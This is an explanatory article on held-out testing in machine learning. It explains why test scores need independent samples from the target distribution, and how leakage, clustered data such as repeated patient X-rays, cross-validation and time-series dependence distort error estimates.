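# Why held-out tests need i.i.d. samples from the target distribution, and why such samples are hard to collect

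## What does a held-out test promise, and what does it assume?

A held-out test is the standard way to measure how well a machine learning model works. The developer sets aside some labelled cases, trains the model on the rest, then tests the finished model on the cases set aside. The fraction it gets wrong is an estimate of how often it will err once people use it. Statistical theory justifies this estimate only under certain conditions, which are hard to meet when collecting data.

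Suppose a classifier labels chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not. Its developers test it on 10,000 X-rays from one hospital, 20 from each of 500 patients, and it mislabels 8% of the X-rays. A second hospital wants to know whether to expect the same error rate on its own patients, and with what margin of error.

### Loss, error and the three data sets

In supervised learning, which is machine learning from examples that come with the right answer, a model is a rule f that takes an input x (such as an X-ray) and predicts its label y (pneumonia or not). A loss function, written ℓ, measures how bad each prediction is given the true label. For classification, people mostly use zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. But the choice of loss function belongs to whoever bears the consequences of the errors. *Machine Learning* (Seldin,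 2026) gives the example of a fire alarm, where a false alarm costs 2,000 Danish kroner for the fire brigade and a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000. The same alarm in a more expensive house needs a different loss function.

Two averages of the loss matter here.

test error = [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / n

generalisation error = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The test error is the average loss over the n held-out cases. The generalisation error is the expected loss on a new case (X, Y) from the target distribution, which is the distribution of cases that people will use the model on and want to make a claim about. Some researchers doubt that such a distribution exists outside the mathematics. We can compute the test error from the held-out cases and use it to estimate the generalisation error, which we can't observe.

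A model's error on its training data can't replace a held-out test, because a model can memorise that data. The nearest-neighbour rule, for example, labels a new case by copying the label of the most similar training case. Each training case is most similar to itself, so the rule's training error is zero, however badly it does elsewhere. Seldin gives an extreme example in which a learner predicts from student numbers whether each student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The learner is trained on n students drawn at random from 2n. Memorising their answers gives it a training error of zero, but it can only guess for the students it hasn't seen. They make up at least half of the total, so its true error is at least 25%.

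Developers usually divide their data into three sets. They fit the model to the training set, use the validation set to choose among candidates (how many neighbours to consult, which network, when to stop training), and keep the test set for the final measurement. They need a separate test set because the winning candidate's validation error is too low, since luck on those particular cases helped it win. Seldin compares the choice to picking an archer for a tournament after one trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one of them will hit the bullseye by luck and be picked. A developer who compares two finished models on the test set and keeps the better one has used it as a validation set, whatever the file is called.

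Cases are i.i.d., short for independent and identically distributed, if each comes from the same distribution and no case carries information about another. Cases are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Exchangeability is the weaker property because it allows cases to depend on each other. For example, if a hat contains a −1 and a +1 and you draw both, the first draw determines the second, but the draws are still exchangeable because either order is equally likely.

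### From punch cards to the Common Task Framework

The held-out test came out of character recognition. In 1959, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs built a scanner and used it to collect 1,800 characters, the 26 capital letters and 10 digits from each of 50 writers. They reported that they could not reproduce the results of a method by Woody Bledsoe. Bledsoe asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed him the punch cards. Bledsoe trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other 10, with an error of about 60%. Hardt and Recht think this may have been the first train-test split (*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, 2021). Splitting by writer kept anyone's handwriting from appearing in both sets, which splitting by individual character would not have done.

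Such shared tests were little used in the 1970s and caught on in the late 1980s, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Much of the push came from DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, which had funded a lot of artificial intelligence research that failed to deliver. Charles Wayne, who managed its 1986 speech recognition programme, enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to curate shared data sets and judged success by performance on them. This arrangement became known as the Common Task Framework. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists its components as a concrete learning problem, public data for building models, and scoring on data the models have not seen. According to one recollection quoted by Hardt and Recht, researchers who had at first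 objected to two tests a year began to evaluate themselves every hour.

### The guarantee

Suppose the model is fixed, and somebody now draws n test cases i.i.d. from the target distribution. Two things follow.

The test error is an unbiased estimate of the generalisation error. Each test case is drawn from the same distribution as future cases, so its expected loss equals the generalisation error, and so does the expected average loss over n test cases. In terms of exchangeability, any test case could have swapped places with a future case without changing the model.

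The test error is also probably close. For any loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a miss of size e or more:

P(|test error − generalisation error| ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for e gives the margin at 95% confidence, e = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n). For n = 10,000, the margin is √(3.69 / 20,000) = 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the conditions held for the X-ray classifier, its developers could report a generalisation error between 6.6% and 9.4%.

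Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and a test on 100 cases leaves a margin of 13.6 points. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% only widens the margin at n = 10,000 from 1.4 points to 1.6. Hoeffding's bound gives a wider margin than necessary for error rates, because it covers every loss between 0 and 1. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a Clopper-Pearson interval, which is calculated from exact binomial probabilities, and reports a margin of at most ±1 point for 10,000 cases. At an error rate near 8%, that margin would be about half a point.

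The formula does not depend on the number of parameters in the model, the training method, the size of the population or the shape of the distribution. A developer can therefore build the model by any heuristic and still get a valid measurement. Hardt and Recht point out that this is the whole appeal of a held-out test, since there would be little need to hold data out if theory could guarantee a model's performance beforehand.

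The 95% refers to the random draw of the test set. A given model's generalisation error is fixed, but its measured error depends on which cases land in the test set. On average, at least 95 of every 100 test sets drawn this way would give an error within 1.4 points of the generalisation error. A developer who has one of the others has no way to tell. Seldin compares this developer to someone who flips a fair coin 1,000 times and sees only heads, which can happen and can't be helped.

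### Three conditions

Drawing on the theory of psychological testing, Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which a test score supports a conclusion about expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, they must be an i.i.d. sample, and the sample must be large enough. Freiesleben and Zezulka call these conditions sufficient but not strictly necessary. For time series, for instance, an assumption such as stationarity (roughly, that the statistical pattern stays the same over time) can replace i.i.d. sampling.

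That list omits the target population because Freiesleben and Zezulka define expected error over whatever distribution the test data came from, so the test data match it automatically. They treat the step to other data as a separate inference, "extrapolation", which needs its own evidence. This separation suits philosophy of science, but a hospital buying a classifier mainly cares about extrapolation. Since Hoeffding's formula already accounts for sample size, it is more useful for the buyer to split the i.i.d. condition and include the target population. Test cases then have to be independent of the model, independent of each other, and drawn from the target population.

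The test cases stop being independent of the model if information about them reaches it before the test. The X-ray developers may have trained on other images of the same 500 patients, which is a form of leakage. Or they may have tried forty versions of the classifier on these 10,000 images and kept the best, so the chosen model depends on earlier test scores, which is called adaptivity. Either way, the test cases are no longer interchangeable with future ones, and the test error becomes biased, usually too low. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that some adaptivity is tolerable with a wider margin or a larger test set.

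Dependence among test cases can make their average unreliable even when every case comes from the target distribution. If someone flips a fair coin once and records the result 10,000 times, the entries are identically distributed and their average is an unbiased estimate of one half. But the average is always 0 or 1, so it always misses by half. Seldin sets the construction of such an example as an exercise, to show that independence is more than a technicality in the proof. The proof bounds the expectation of an exponential of the summed losses. Independence allows that expectation to be written as a product of n factors, one per case, which makes the probability of a large miss shrink exponentially with n. Without independence, this step is unavailable and the proof doesn't support the margin of 1.4 points. The X-rays fall between the copied coin flip and an independent sample. Twenty images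 of one patient show the same ribs and perhaps the same pacemaker and disease, so a classifier that misreads one of them will probably misread others. The 10,000 images of 500 patients are therefore equivalent to fewer than 10,000 independent cases, by a factor that statisticians call the design effect.

A held-out test also assumes that its samples come from the target distribution. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and applied to Twitter. People can read both, since both are in English, but the model's accuracy can change dramatically. The X-rays of all 500 patients come from one hospital, with its own machines, referral habits and mix of patients. They may be enough to support a claim about that hospital next month, but they cover only a small part of the target if the claim is about hospitals in general, and another 10,000 images from the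 same hospital would not help. Sometimes the model itself changes the target. Seldin mentions predictions of congestion on a network link, which stop being true as soon as operators use them to reroute traffic.

### Three parts of the gap

Each condition has its own share in the distance between the score and the truth. Recht and colleagues wrote down a decomposition of this kind to compare error on two test sets, an old one and a new one. With the target population in place of the new test set, it becomes:

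generalisation error − test error = adaptivity or leakage + sampling error + distribution gap

To make the parts exact, write G for the generalisation error, T for the test error and C for the model's expected error on the collection distribution, which is the distribution of cases that the data-gathering process in fact delivers. Then

G − T = E[C − T] + ((C − T) − E[C − T]) + (G − C)

where the expectation E runs over imagined repetitions of the whole exercise, from gathering the data to the final test. The term E[C − T] is the average amount by which the test flatters the model, and is zero when the test cases are independent of it. The bracket in the middle is the luck of the one test that the developers actually ran. The distribution gap, G − C, would remain even with infinitely many test cases and a perfectly sealed test set.

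Some invented numbers show how the parts add up. Suppose the X-ray classifier would err on 15% of images across all the hospitals that might buy it, and on 10% of new images from the hospital where it was developed. Suppose leakage and adaptivity lower the measured error by 1.5 points on average. The test error was 8%, so the total gap is 7 points, of which 5 come from the difference between distributions, 1.5 from leakage and adaptivity, and 0.5 from chance. Hoeffding's inequality covers only the part due to chance, and its margin of 1.4 points is too narrow even for that because some patients appear more than once in the test set.

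The developers see only one number, 8%, and cannot separate the parts by looking at it. Recht and colleagues make the same point about telling adaptivity from a distribution gap, and had to compare many models to make progress. Sampling error, which they call the "generalization gap" (a name other writers use for other things), is the only part that comes with a formula, and papers report it as an error bar. Leakage and adaptivity mostly make a model look better than it is. A distribution gap can go either way, since the target may be easier than the pool, and there is no general reason to expect it to be small. The Max Planck Institute article notes that accuracy figures do not carry over from one data set to another, even when the two are similar.

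### What a random split secures

Hardt and Recht write that, in theory, the best way to test a model is to collect a large fresh sample. But fresh data cost too much to collect for every model, so developers gather one pool and split it. The usual method is a random split, which assigns each case to the training set or the test set by chance.

Randomly splitting a pool of N cases does give a guarantee for a model that existed before the split. The model's loss on each case is a number between 0 and 1, and the test set is a random draw of n of these N losses without replacement. Hoeffding's bound still holds, as Seldin explains, for the distance between the average of the n losses drawn and the average of all N. The draws depend on each other, but this helps, because when high losses come out early, the remaining losses are lower on average and later draws tend to pull the average back.

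The theorem holds however the pool was collected, whether it contains 50,000 X-rays from one hospital or one X-ray copied 50,000 times. All the randomness comes from the random draw, and the test part estimates an average over the pool. If the model was trained on the rest of the pool, the result is slightly weaker because the model changes with the split, but it still concerns only the pool. Averaged over all possible splits, the test error equals the error that models trained this way make on cases from the pool that they did not train on.

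A random split makes the two parts of a pool resemble each other, but it doesn't make either part resemble the target distribution. If the pool was an i.i.d. sample from the target, the test part is one too, and the full guarantee applies. Seldin remarks that with i.i.d. data one could just as well take the first cases for training and the last for testing. In practice, people shuffle because real files often have an order, such as alphabetical, that would otherwise put different kinds of cases in the two parts. Shuffling fixes this because a shuffled list is exchangeable whatever it contains.

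The resemblance between the training and test parts can even make the test misleading. If the hospital's portable scanner leaves a mark in the corner of the image, and staff mostly use that scanner on the sickest patients, a classifier can score well by detecting the mark. Because the mark is equally common in both parts of the pool, this shortcut works as well on the test images as it did in training. Repeated patients cause a similar problem. Suppose the archive holds 20 images of each patient and the developers put a random fifth of the images in the test part. For a patient with one image in the test, the chance that none of the other 19 went into training is 0.2 to the power 19, which is less than one in a trillion. Practically every patient in the test therefore also appears in the training data. The score is a good measure of performance on further images of the same patients, but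 most buyers want to know how the classifier will perform on new ones.

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers compared image classifiers for about a decade, with every chance to tune their models to its test images. Recht and colleagues describe a split that would have been very useful for measuring the effect of this tuning. If ImageNet's creators had gathered twice the test data, divided it at random and hidden one half for several years, the hidden half would have been new i.i.d. data from the original test distribution. Any difference in accuracy between the halves beyond sampling error would have been due to the tuning. Recht and colleagues know of no such hidden half. Even if it existed, it would not have measured the distribution gap, because both halves would have come from the same collection process.

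The 8% describes the classifier's results on the first hospital's archive. The developers can use it as a forecast for the second hospital only if they have reason to believe that the two hospitals' patients, scanners and referral habits are alike in the ways that affect the classifier's errors. Otherwise, they need labelled X-rays from the second hospital.

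## What does dependence between samples do to a test score?

The X-ray developers have 20 images of each patient. If the test set contains several images of the same patient, the test error is still right on average, but it varies more than the usual margin of error allows. If images of the same patient are in both the training set and the test set, the test error is wrong on average, usually too low, and adding more test images of the same kind doesn't correct it.

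### Several test images of one patient

Suppose a test set contains n images, m from each patient, and none of these patients appear in the training data. Let v be the variance of the loss on one image, and r the correlation between the losses on two images of the same patient. Losses on different patients are independent.

The variance of the average loss is the sum of the covariances over all n² ordered pairs of images, divided by n². In n of these pairs an image meets itself, which contributes v. In another n(m − 1) pairs, two different images of one patient meet, which contributes rv. All other pairs contribute nothing. Therefore

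variance of the test error = [nv + n(m − 1)rv] / n² = (v/n) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

If the samples were independent, the variance would be v/n. Dependence multiplies this by 1 + (m − 1)r, a factor called the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Statisticians developed the design effect for surveys that interview several people in one neighbourhood. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) applies it to classifiers tested on several texts by the same person.

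With 20 images per patient and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so 10,000 images give about as precise an estimate as 952 independent ones. If the classifier is right on 90% of images, v is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. For independent images, the 95% margin would be 1.96 × √(0.09/10,000), or about 0.6 points. (Hoeffding's more cautious margin was 1.4 points.) The margin grows with the square root of the design effect, so having 20 images per patient widens it to 1.9 points.

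The 10,000 images have an effective sample size of 10,000 if r is 0 and 500, the number of patients, if r is 1. The coin flip recorded 10,000 times is a single cluster with r = 1, so its effective sample size is 1.

Taking more images of the same patients helps less and less. With 500 patients and r = 0.5, one image per patient is equivalent to 500 independent images, two per patient to 667, and twenty per patient to 952. The total can't exceed 1,000, the number of patients divided by r, so X-raying 1,001 people once each would be better than taking any number of images of these 500.

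The correlation r is the share of the variance in the classifier's loss that lies between patients, so it can differ between two classifiers tested on the same images. It also depends on the quantity being estimated, so a data set has no single effective sample size. In an experiment on clustered documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent ones for a threshold at the median score, but 621 for a threshold at the 95th percentile. The correlation can also be very high. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a language model test with about 45 questions on each maintenance rule, measured it at about 0.9, and accounting for it widened the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5.

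When patients contribute different numbers of images, Anglin recommends approximating m by the average number per patient. This approximation fails if the numbers vary a lot. Suppose 250 patients have one image each and 250 have 39 each, which still makes 10,000 images and an average of 20 per patient. If we count pairs again, m is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n, which is about 38. The design effect is then 19.5, and the effective sample size is 512 instead of 952.

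Developers also have to estimate r, possibly from few patients. Anglin simulated a classifier whose accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people, so r was about 0.1. With 20 people and about 30 texts from each, 95% intervals based on the effective sample size contained the true value 93.0% of the time. Coverage rose to 94.7% when Anglin also replaced 1.96 with the larger multiplier from the t distribution for 20 people, which accounts for the 600 texts showing how accuracy varies among only 20 people.

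A cautious developer can use the number of patients as the sample size. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) treats 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 subjects as 30 independent units when the claim concerns new subjects. The design effect also gives 30 if r = 1, but it gives 57 if r = 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality holds for patients without any assumption about r, because the patients are independent and each patient's average loss lies between 0 and 1. With n = 500 patients, the margin is 6.1 points.

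### Copies in the training data

Suppose somebody labels the X-rays by flipping a fair coin for each one. Nothing in an image can predict its label, so the true accuracy of every classifier is 50%. The developers use the nearest-neighbour rule, and a share d of the test images have an exact copy in the training set, label included. The rule finds these copies and gets all of those test images right, and it gets half of the others right by luck.

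accuracy = d + (1 − d)/2

If 10% of the test images have copies, the measured accuracy is 55%. It rises to 65% if 30% have copies, and to 100% if all of them do. With 10,000 test images and d = 0.3, the usual margin of error is about 0.9 points, so the developers would be very sure of a figure that is 15 points too high.

Most models memorise less of their training data than the nearest-neighbour rule does. If a fraction d of the test cases are copies of training cases, and a model has accuracy a on new cases and c on cases it has trained on, its measured accuracy is (1 − d)a + dc, which exceeds the true accuracy by d(c − a). A model that can't memorise individual cases, such as naive Bayes, has c close to a, so copies hardly affect its score. Naive Bayes summarises each class by a few averages, which one extra row barely changes. A decision tree with no size limit keeps dividing the training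 data until it has fitted every row, so c is 1 unless rows with identical features have different labels.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this by copying test rows into the training data on up to 2,047 data sets and recording how much the AUC rose. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The table gives the average rise divided by its standard deviation across data sets.

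| Model | 5% of test rows copied | 10% copied | 30% copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Decision tree | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.38 |

The order mostly follows the models' capacity to memorise, which isn't the same as their capacity to predict. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, is often very accurate, but its default settings limit the depth of each tree, which restricts memorising. The exact figures call for some caution, because Roth ran naive Bayes and XGBoost on only about half of the data sets, and these standardised effects are not strictly comparable across different collections. In plain AUC, the gap in inflation between logistic regression and the decision tree grew from 0.011 with 5%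 copies to 0.064 with 30%.

A classifier can learn to recognise a patient and recall the diagnosis even when the patient's X-rays are not identical. How much it gains this way depends on how strongly the labels within a patient agree. The design effect can be large even when this gain is small, as *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?* (2026) argues for health surveys that sample people in clusters. If each cluster has 200 people and the correlation within clusters is 0.01, the design effect is about 3 because the clusters are large, but knowing a person's cluster barely helps to predict their health. In the US surveys that the paper analysed, the correlation of the outcome within clusters was between 0.002 and 0.012, so a random split gave models little to exploit. A random split gives a model much more to exploit when a patient has 20 X-rays and pneumonia in all of them.

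Repeating the random split doesn't remove this bias. Baygin and colleagues note that the scores may agree closely from split to split, because the training and test sets share subjects in every split.

### Cross-validation

Developers with little data often use K-fold cross-validation. They shuffle the cases, split them into K equal parts called folds, and train K models, each on all the folds but one. They test each model on the fold left out of its training and average the errors over all n cases. Each case is used for testing once and for training K − 1 times, which makes the errors dependent even when the data are i.i.d.

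Dependence between samples can make a test score too low. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each test fold is a single case. If 50 of 100 cases are positive, removing a positive case leaves 49 positives among the other 99, while removing a negative case leaves 50. A model that has learned only the average label therefore gives every positive case a slightly lower prediction than every negative one, so its AUC is 0 instead of 0.5.

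*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) reports this effect in ordinary models. On random data, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23, while random forests and nearest neighbours, which depend less on the average label, had 0.48. The remedy is to drop a random training case with the opposite label to each held-out case, which keeps the balance of labels constant. On 49 real data sets, this raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81.

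A more common problem is that the margin is too narrow. The variance of a cross-validation estimate depends on three numbers. Write a₁ for the variance of the error on one case, a₂ for the covariance between two errors in the same fold, and a₃ for the covariance between two errors in different folds. Counting pairs as before gives

variance = [a₁ + (n/K − 1)a₂ + (n − n/K)a₃] / n

Errors in the same fold are correlated because the same model made them, and a model with unlucky training data will do badly on the whole fold. Errors in different folds are correlated because their models share training data. With ten folds, each model trains on nine, and any two models share eight. The usual confidence interval is calculated with the within-fold covariance a₂ and the between-fold covariance a₃ both set to zero.

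In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) simulated 90 i.i.d. cases with 1,000 features, only four of which affected the label. They fitted a logistic regression and computed 90% intervals in the usual way. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. A correlation of about 0.02 between errors is enough to cause this, because with 90 cases and ten folds the bracket in the formula is a₁ + 8a₂ + 81a₃. In simpler problems with 100 cases and 20 features, the intervals missed 14% or 18% of the time, depending on how predictable the labels were. Roth also found a shortfall on real data sets.

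The developers can't correct the interval by estimating the covariances from the same run. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution. Bad luck shared by all K models raises all the errors together, and in a single run this can't be distinguished from a higher expected error. Averaging the squares and products of the errors gives estimates of a₁ + g², a₂ + g² and a₃ + g², where g is the expected error, so there are three equations for four unknowns.

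Bates and colleagues avoid this problem by running cross-validation many times. They set one fold aside, cross-validate on the rest, and compare the result with the error on that fold. After repeating this over many random splits, they average the squared differences and subtract the part due to the fold's small size. This estimates how far cross-validation's result typically is from the true error. In a simulation with 200 cases and 1,000 features, the share of intervals that missed the true error fell from 21% to 8%, and the intervals became about 1.7 times as wide. The method takes much more computing, since each of the 200 random splits needs its own cross-validations.

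Even with a correct interval, cross-validation can be a poor estimate of one particular model's error. A hospital will use one model fitted to one training set, but cross-validation averages over K models fitted to slightly different sets. For least-squares linear regression with normally distributed noise, Bates and colleagues prove that the cross-validation estimate is independent of the fitted model's own error given the features, so the developers would learn as much about that error by cross-validating on a second data set with the same features and fresh labels. Cross-validation is better understood as an estimate of the training method's average performance.

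### Dependence that fades with time

Samples in a time series don't come in separate groups, such as patients, that can be counted as independent. Suppose a model checks a pump every minute for signs of a fault. If the model is wrong now, it will probably be wrong a minute later, but its errors next week may be almost unrelated.

For such data, learning theorists usually replace the i.i.d. assumption with two others. The series must be stationary, meaning that its statistical pattern stays the same over time, and mixing, meaning that the dependence between past and future fades as the gap between them grows. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimating β-mixing coefficients*, use a common measure of this dependence, β(a). An event involving both the readings up to now and those from a steps ahead onwards has one probability under the true distribution and may have another if past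 and future were independent. The coefficient β(a) is the largest possible difference between these two probabilities, and the series is β-mixing if β(a) tends to zero as a grows.

The next step is to cut the series into blocks, a technique that Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, trace to work by Bernstein in 1927. Divide n readings into 2k consecutive blocks of length m, and take every other block. The k chosen blocks have gaps of m readings between them, so they are nearly independent. Now pretend that they are fully independent. This changes the probability of any event by at most (k − 1)β(m). Hoeffding's inequality applies to the k block averages, since each lies between 0 and 1. Doing the same for the skipped blocks and adding the two chances of a miss gives, for a model fixed in advance,

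P(|test error − generalisation error| ≥ e) ≤ 4 exp(−2ke²) + 2(k − 1)β(m)

The number of blocks replaces n in the exponential. Suppose the pump has 10,000 readings, about a week's worth, and β(a) = exp(−a/5). Blocks of 50 readings give k = 100. The second term is then about 0.009, and the margin at 95% confidence is 15 points, compared with 1.4 for independent readings. Blocks of 40 would increase k but raise the second term to 0.083, which is over 5%, so the inequality would give no 95% margin.

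Most of those 15 points arise because the proof is conservative. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each block average, so it has to allow for the model being wrong on a whole block at once. In *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024) point out that this treats the series as if it repeated every reading many times. They instead use an inequality based on the variance of a block. For a wide range of models trained to minimise squared error, they show that slow fading of dependence then affects only terms that become negligible as the sample grows.

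In the pump example, suppose the correlation between two errors *a* minutes apart is exp(−*a*/5). Counting pairs then gives a design effect of 1 + 2 × (exp(−1/5) + exp(−2/5) + …), or about 10, which means the score's variance is about 10 times what it would be with independent samples. At 90% accuracy the margin is 1.9 points, almost the same as for the repeated X-rays. Calculating this margin requires a normal approximation and known correlations.

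All of these margins require an assumption about how fast the dependence fades. If β(a) falls exponentially, the block length only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of n, so the number of usable blocks grows almost as fast as n. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes exponential fading for Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the present one. If β(a) falls only like 1/aˢ, the calculation by McDonald and colleagues requires the block length to grow faster than n to the power 1/(1 + s). Ignoring constants, 10,000 readings then yield at most about 1,000 usable blocks for s = 3 and about 100 for s = 1. If some of the dependence never fades, for instance because this pump has a manufacturing quirk that other pumps don't have, no amount of data from it can replace data from other pumps.

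Researchers disagree about whether anyone can know the rate. McDonald and colleagues wrote in 2011 that researchers never test mixing assumptions, and that many published error bounds are useless on real data because nobody knows the coefficients. Mohri and Rostamizadeh had been more hopeful, noting that one can check mixing and estimate its parameters in some cases, such as Gaussian and Markov processes. McDonald and colleagues then built an estimator of β(a) that needs only a single series, and *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (2021) added more estimators and tests. These methods converge on the truth as the series grows, but convergence alone doesn't show how close they are after 10,000 readings. McDonald and colleagues give an error bound for a version of their estimator at a fixed sample size, but the bound contains β(m), so using it still requires an assumption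 about the rate.

In a time series, the test readings also depend on the past readings that the model learned from. Mohri and Rostamizadeh observe that earlier theory ignored this dependence, so they define the generalisation error as the expected loss given the training series. A week of testing estimates the model's long-run average error, but if the pump has been running hot for the last ten minutes, the expected error over the next minute may be far from that average.

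## Why are training and test samples so often dependent?

Data tend to be collected in groups of related samples, because recruiting a new patient or driving to a new city takes far more time and money than taking another X-ray of the same patient or another photograph of the same street. A random split then puts samples from the same group in both the training and test sets.

Sharing people or units between training and test data spoils a test for some claims but not others. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) counts such sharing as leakage unless the claim concerns data with the same dependence. If a phone only has to recognise its owner's voice, the developers should test it on new recordings of the owner, so the training and test data must share a speaker. If a classifier has to diagnose new patients, no test patient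 should appear in its training data.

### People, devices and sites

Parkinson's disease affects the voice, so researchers have tried to detect it from recordings of people holding a vowel. One public data set has 195 recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom have the disease. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, report an AUC of 0.892 when they split these data by recording, and 0.780 when they kept each person's recordings together. Each person made six or seven recordings, so a split by recording can put the same person in both the training and test sets, and the model can partly recognise the speaker instead of the disease.

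Datta and Miranda Soberanis also tried to estimate symptom severity in 42 patients from about 140 recordings of each. When they split the data by recording, their model explained about a tenth of the variation in severity, but when they split it by patient, the model did slightly worse than predicting the average severity for everyone. A random forest, a more flexible model, did not restore the lost performance on either data set, so the original model's simplicity does not explain the loss.

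Devices also affect the data they record. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained models to locate a person in two old mines from a smartphone's magnetic field readings. The local distortions that reveal a position are at most about 1.2 microtesla, and a phone's own error can reach 0.45, so differences between phones can look much like differences between places. On a scale from 0 to 1, a random split overestimated the score by 0.14 for a new phone and by 0.41 for a new person. The gap may be smaller for phones because each person carried several at once, so a held-out phone could have recorded the same walks as the others.

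Laboratories and hospitals create the same kind of dependence. Korkmaz (2026) notes in *bioLeak* that biological samples from one batch, scanner or site share technical effects. If one batch contains more samples from sick people than another, a model can use these effects to predict the disease, much as it can use the mark that the portable X-ray scanner left in the corner of the image.

### Exact and near duplicates

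Some security researchers convert program files into images and train classifiers to recognise malicious software from the images. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examined three published splits of these images. Between 36% and 51% of the test images had an exact or near duplicate in the training set.

Exact copies are easy to find with a hash function, which turns each file into a short code. Identical files always get the same code, so a computer can compare codes instead of whole files. But changing a single pixel usually changes the whole code, so hashing usually misses near-copies. In AndroDex, another collection in the malware audit, 44.3% of test images had a duplicate in training under a random split, and removing identical files would have lowered that figure by only 32.3 percentage points.

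A perceptual hash finds near duplicates by giving similar images similar codes. *MONET* (2026) describes a common version. It converts the image to greyscale, shrinks it to 32 × 32 pixels, and applies a cosine transform, which expresses the image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns. It then keeps the 64 coarsest patterns and records a 1 for each one stronger than the median and a 0 for the rest. Two images count as near duplicates if their codes differ in only a few of the 64 positions. *E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) allows up to six differences.

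This method sometimes matches unrelated images and sometimes misses true matches. The code records only an image's rough layout, so unrelated images can have similar codes, and *MONET* found some whose codes differed in a single position. Lobandi and colleagues first grouped all images connected by a chain of matches, which put 76,558 product photographs on white backgrounds in one group. They then compared each image with the centre of a group instead. *Dataset Collections* (2026) checked 5,000 pairs of 3D medical images by hand and concluded that perceptual hashing was usually right about the pairs it flagged but missed many others, so counts based on it are probably too low.

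Duplicates are much rarer in some data sets. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found strict matches in the training data for 1.54% of ImageNet's test images. Removing copies also doesn't always lower the score. *WasteBench* (2026) removed 26 test images of floating litter that had copies in the training or validation data, and the detection score rose from 0.914 to 0.926, apparently because the copied images were harder than the others.

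### Overlapping public collections

Merging public data sets can create duplicates that none of them contained on its own. Lobandi and colleagues audited nine public collections of electronic-waste photographs, containing 87,830 images. They found that 42% of the images were exact or altered copies of others in the same collection. Removing only the exact copies left 79,738 images, and 49% of those had a near duplicate in another collection, nearly always because three of the collections were versions or re-uploads of one another. A developer who trained a model on one of these three and tested it on another would be testing it largely on its training photographs, even though the test data would seem to come from outside.

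*Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) found similar overlap among collections of human ratings of image captions. The training set of one collection, Spica, contains 68.4% of the samples in the test set of another, Polaris. File names differ between the collections, so one has to compare the contents to find the overlap.

Lobandi and colleagues also measured how much such copies raise test accuracy. They built a new collection with no near duplicates between the training and test sets, then added duplicates of 37% of the test images back into the training set. The model's accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points against labels from human annotators, but by 3.0 points against labels from other AI models. Those same AI models had labelled the training images, and they usually gave near-identical images the same label, right or wrong, so memorising a duplicate's label helped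 to predict the test label. The human annotators had labelled the test images afresh, so the duplicates carried little information about their answers.

### Neighbouring moments of one recording

Developers often cut a long recording into short windows and treat each window as a separate case. In the mines, each window contained 700 magnetic readings, or about 14 seconds of walking, and consecutive windows overlapped by 99.86%. After a random split, almost every test window has a nearly identical neighbour in the training set.

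*CoupleFlow* (2026) studied models that use electrical signals from the scalp to identify which of several voices a person is listening to. The listener attends to the same side for a whole trial, so all windows of the recording from that trial have the same label. Randomly assigning windows to the training and test sets raised accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 points. Holding out whole trials, but letting the same stories appear in both sets, raised it by at most 2.0 points. The models therefore gained from training on other windows of the same trial, and hardly at all from training on the same story.

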